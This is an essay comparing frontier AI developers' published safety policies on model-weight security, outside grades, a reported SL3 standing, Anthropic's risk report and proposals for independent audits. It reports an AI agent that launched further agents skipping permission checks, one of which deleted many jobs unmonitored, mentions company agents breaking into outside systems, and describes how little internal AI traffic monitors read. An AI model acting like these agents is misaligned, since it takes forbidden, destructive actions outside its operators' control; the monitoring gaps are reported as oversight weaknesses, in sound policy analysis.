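American law sets no minimum level of security for AI developers, so much depends on the rules companies set for themselves. The leading companies have published safety policies that promise to guard a model better as it becomes able to do more harm in the wrong hands. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of these policies and found that 11 cover the security of model weights.

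### Five policies

The table shows Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 and the other four as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Company | What triggers stronger protection | What the company promises | If the protection isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to sabotage important work, or to automate research | At least the protections it introduced in 2025 | Depends partly on what competitors do |
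| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Security controls during development from High; further safeguards during development at Critical | No release until the risk is low enough; conditions for halting development |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Security for the weights and safeguards for released models | Conditions for halting release and development |
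| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | A set of measures for each risk level | Stop development if it can't reduce the risk |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Procedures that it "may utilize" | Conditions for halting release, but not development |

METR summarises the security promises as protection against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". That could mean a criminal group, which requires SL3, or a spy agency, which requires at least SL4. xAI would not break a promise if it never used a procedure that its policy says it "may" use.

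All five companies had updated their policies by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. The institute found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule their internal safety advisers, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. It found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

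### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, with version 3.0. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 (2026) lists what the company plans to do in one column and what it recommends to the whole industry in another. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

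The two columns differ most on security:

- For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those of 2025 to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on detecting such threats.
- For models that could automate the work of its researchers, it again recommends roughly SL4. It adds that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should get little help in causing a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats.

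thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the references to SL4 and to insiders as senior as the chief executive. Both are in the column that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, which it judges for itself. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

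Anthropic sets security goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals, not "hard commitments". The first phase of its security research was due by 30 September 2026. In a roadmap update of 19 October, Anthropic (2026) said it had broadly achieved the substance of this goal by building a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices. Outsiders cannot check the prototype, although they can check the deadline.

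### Grades from outside

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

Security against theft belongs to the part of the study called risk treatment, which also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21 per cent. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion in this part would score 54 per cent, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. Many policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps, or promise to develop protections later without specifying them.

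These scores measure promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that promises may not match what companies do. The scores also reflect only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, so a low score may also reflect legal caution.

The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct as well as promises. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts graded nine companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. These are some of the grades for the five companies:

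| Company | Overall (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |

The index is a poor guide to security. None of its 37 indicators is named for security, which can affect the grades only through broader indicators such as "Risk Treatment" and "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions". The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed attacks by its own models. xAI didn't answer the survey, so its grade is based only on public material.

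Published documents can show an outsider which attackers a company says it prepares for, whether it has weakened a promise, and whether two of its statements conflict, but not whether its controls work. Sometimes the company can't tell either. Anthropic's policy promises filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that these filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the contractors who give feedback on its models. During those eleven months, anyone who relied on Anthropic's published documents would have thought it was keeping its promise. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

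### The reported SL3 standing

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were "at or just below" SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. It cited two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies' practices, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Her assessment is slightly harsher than that of the unnamed sources, whose phrase "at or just below" means a company could have reached that level.

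Anthropic and OpenAI both replied to the *Financial Times*, according to Newmoney. Anthropic said that it had worked hard to protect its models, had invested more in recent months, and saw defence against states as a national security matter that needs cooperation between industry and governments. OpenAI called protecting its weights one of its highest priorities and said it uses several layers of defence, including its own most advanced models. Neither company gave a security level in the replies as Newmoney reports them.

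The claim is plausible, especially for Anthropic. Its 2025 security standard did not cover insiders who can request access to the weights, and the company lets its models run in partners' data centres. SL3 does not allow a developer to leave out those insiders or to run its models in partners' data centres.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies. The post takes this to include spies at Anthropic's own hosting companies, and argues that Anthropic probably can't stop them. This is a good argument about the promise's scope, but it isn't evidence about the hosts' actual defences. A deputy head of security at Anthropic added a note to the post.

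Less evidence is available about OpenAI. In July 2025, according to Babel's *FT*, sources there described computers kept offline, fingerprint scanners on some doors, and a rule that nothing connects to the internet without specific approval. Staff on a secret project had to check that colleagues belonged to it before discussing it in shared areas. The shared code repository that employees warned about is of little use in judging whether OpenAI has reached SL3, because RAND's levels cover only the weights.

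### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's own risk report, published on 14 August 2026, supports part of the newspaper's account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, examines the report's appendix on weight security in detail. Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws. It adds that no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers, though it can judge its own security much better than that of its competitors.

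According to the report, three trends make theft harder to prevent:

- Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, and some of them are less mature in security than others.
- AI models improve faster than defences do, so attackers with access to good models gain an advantage.
- Stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as other ways of getting at a model's abilities become harder, for example because of identity checks or defences against distillation.

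Because of the third trend, a developer that blocks distillation should expect more attempts to steal its weights, and should plan its spending on the two defenses together.

The appendix lists ten controls. Most also appear in Anthropic's 2025 account, including egress limits, approval by two people and hardware keys. Others include making staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour and rejecting sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but blacked them out, and readers can't tell which six. A caveat on the egress limits could matter much more than one on the hourly logins, so the list gives only a rough idea of how secure the weights are.

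The rest of the report is more useful, because it describes failures:

- In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. This is probably the same episode that the press described as a lucky guess about the model's location. The model was within their reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached any weights.
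- An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. No monitor covered these agents. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, and it can't confirm its belief that the deletion was a mistake.
- Anthropic's monitors read only part of its internal AI traffic. For one broad category, the share is 0.2 per cent, and rud.is points out that all of the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened there. If the monitor picks exchanges at random, an incident of 100 exchanges has about an 18 per cent chance that the monitor reads even one of them.

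The report covers the period up to 15 July, so it can't show what Anthropic's investments since then have achieved. But a company trying to look good would be unlikely to disclose these incidents voluntarily, so its admission about states and insiders is more credible than its list of controls.

### How an audit could settle the question

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims using information that the public can't see. They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

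- AAL-1 is the best of what outside assessors do today. They depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge particular systems.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and look at the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

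An auditor checking an SL3 claim could test many of the measures on RAND's list. The auditor could list every account that can copy the weights and see whether more than 20 people hold one. A tester could switch off one of the two layers of defence and try to get past the other. Someone would also have to look for forgotten copies, inspect the partners' data centres, and ask engineers what they do when the approval system is slow. Much of this is impossible using only documents that the company has selected, so AAL-2 is probably the lowest level at which an audit could establish whether Anthropic and OpenAI meet SL3. Even a good audit would not show whether the measures would stop a determined criminal group.

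The auditor also has to be free to report problems. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that supervises auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, and new ways of paying for audits, since an auditor who depends on the company's fee has a reason to go easy on it.

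Anthropic's policy contains some of these safeguards. It bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and lets them see nearly everything in a risk report. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the report covers a model that can automate research and the blacked-out passages keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether both conditions are met. A separate yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

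Outside experts given internal access have found problems that published documents didn't show. One of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use and found several new weaknesses, according to rud.is, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. The review covered automated research, not theft, but it shows that a reviewer with access can publicly disagree with a developer.

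Security findings are harder to publish than most, because thieves can use a list of missing controls to decide where to start. Brundage and colleagues suggest a shortened public report and a full one for the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator. For an SL3 audit, the public version could give the result, the date, the systems covered and the number of unmet measures without naming them. Even a result of "below SL3" might encourage some attackers, so the company could get a few months to close the worst gaps before publication. The findings should expire when the systems change, since a result can become misleading within days or weeks.

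Requirements and commitments to conduct audits are becoming more common. Illinois will require audits from 2028. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. An audit of one small product, like a narrow SOC 2 report, would reveal nothing about the security of the model weights.

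### Why aren't the companies further along?

Security experts blame the cost, the fear of falling behind competitors and the lack of government involvement, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Going beyond SL3 means cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the models. Rosen said this would slow the adjustment and improvement of models and have a real economic cost.

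Expense alone is a weak excuse for not meeting RAND's SL4, which calls for about 100 security staff. At $500,000 per person, the team would cost $50 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. Lost research time is probably the bigger obstacle. If a security review delays an experiment by two days, the researchers may learn of a mistake two days later, and a competitor without the review gets ahead.

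Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its policy, saying that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence. This is more convincing as an argument against pausing than against improving security, because a company can keep training models while it removes unused permissions. A company whose weights are stolen also loses much of the lead it was trying to protect.

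If three competing companies have similar models and one guards its weights badly, a thief will target that company, and the public gains little from the money the other two spent on security. This is a good reason for a rule that binds all of them.

Rosen also argues that companies need the government's classified threat assessments and security expertise. This is hard to dispute for defence against states, since a private company can't know which flaws foreign agencies are using or find out who secretly works for them. The need for such help doesn't explain a failure to reach SL3, because hardware keys, background checks and a ban on private copies of the weights require no secret information, and RAND published its list of measures in 2024.

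Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic has suggested that governments make certain security practices a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. In a post on frontier model security, it argued that this would work much like broad regulation, because many developers rent their computers from the same few providers.

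The main objection to requiring a fixed list of measures is that the list goes out of date and companies will then do only what it requires. A rule could instead name the attackers that a developer has to stop and let the developer choose the measures, as the European Code of Practice does, provided that someone independent tests the result. Small developers would need an exemption, or a threshold high enough to leave them out.

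Legal duties would also help when a company doesn't want to answer questions. After Anthropic's July disclosure, members of Congress asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether the three incidents were the only ones. A later letter from Rep. Casar's office listed both among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. In September, the company reported a fourth incident.

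A legal requirement to reach SL3 would be easier to defend than one to reach SL4. RAND's experts disagreed far more about SL4. A deadline for SL4 would make sense only after someone has shown that a company can meet it while serving millions of customers.
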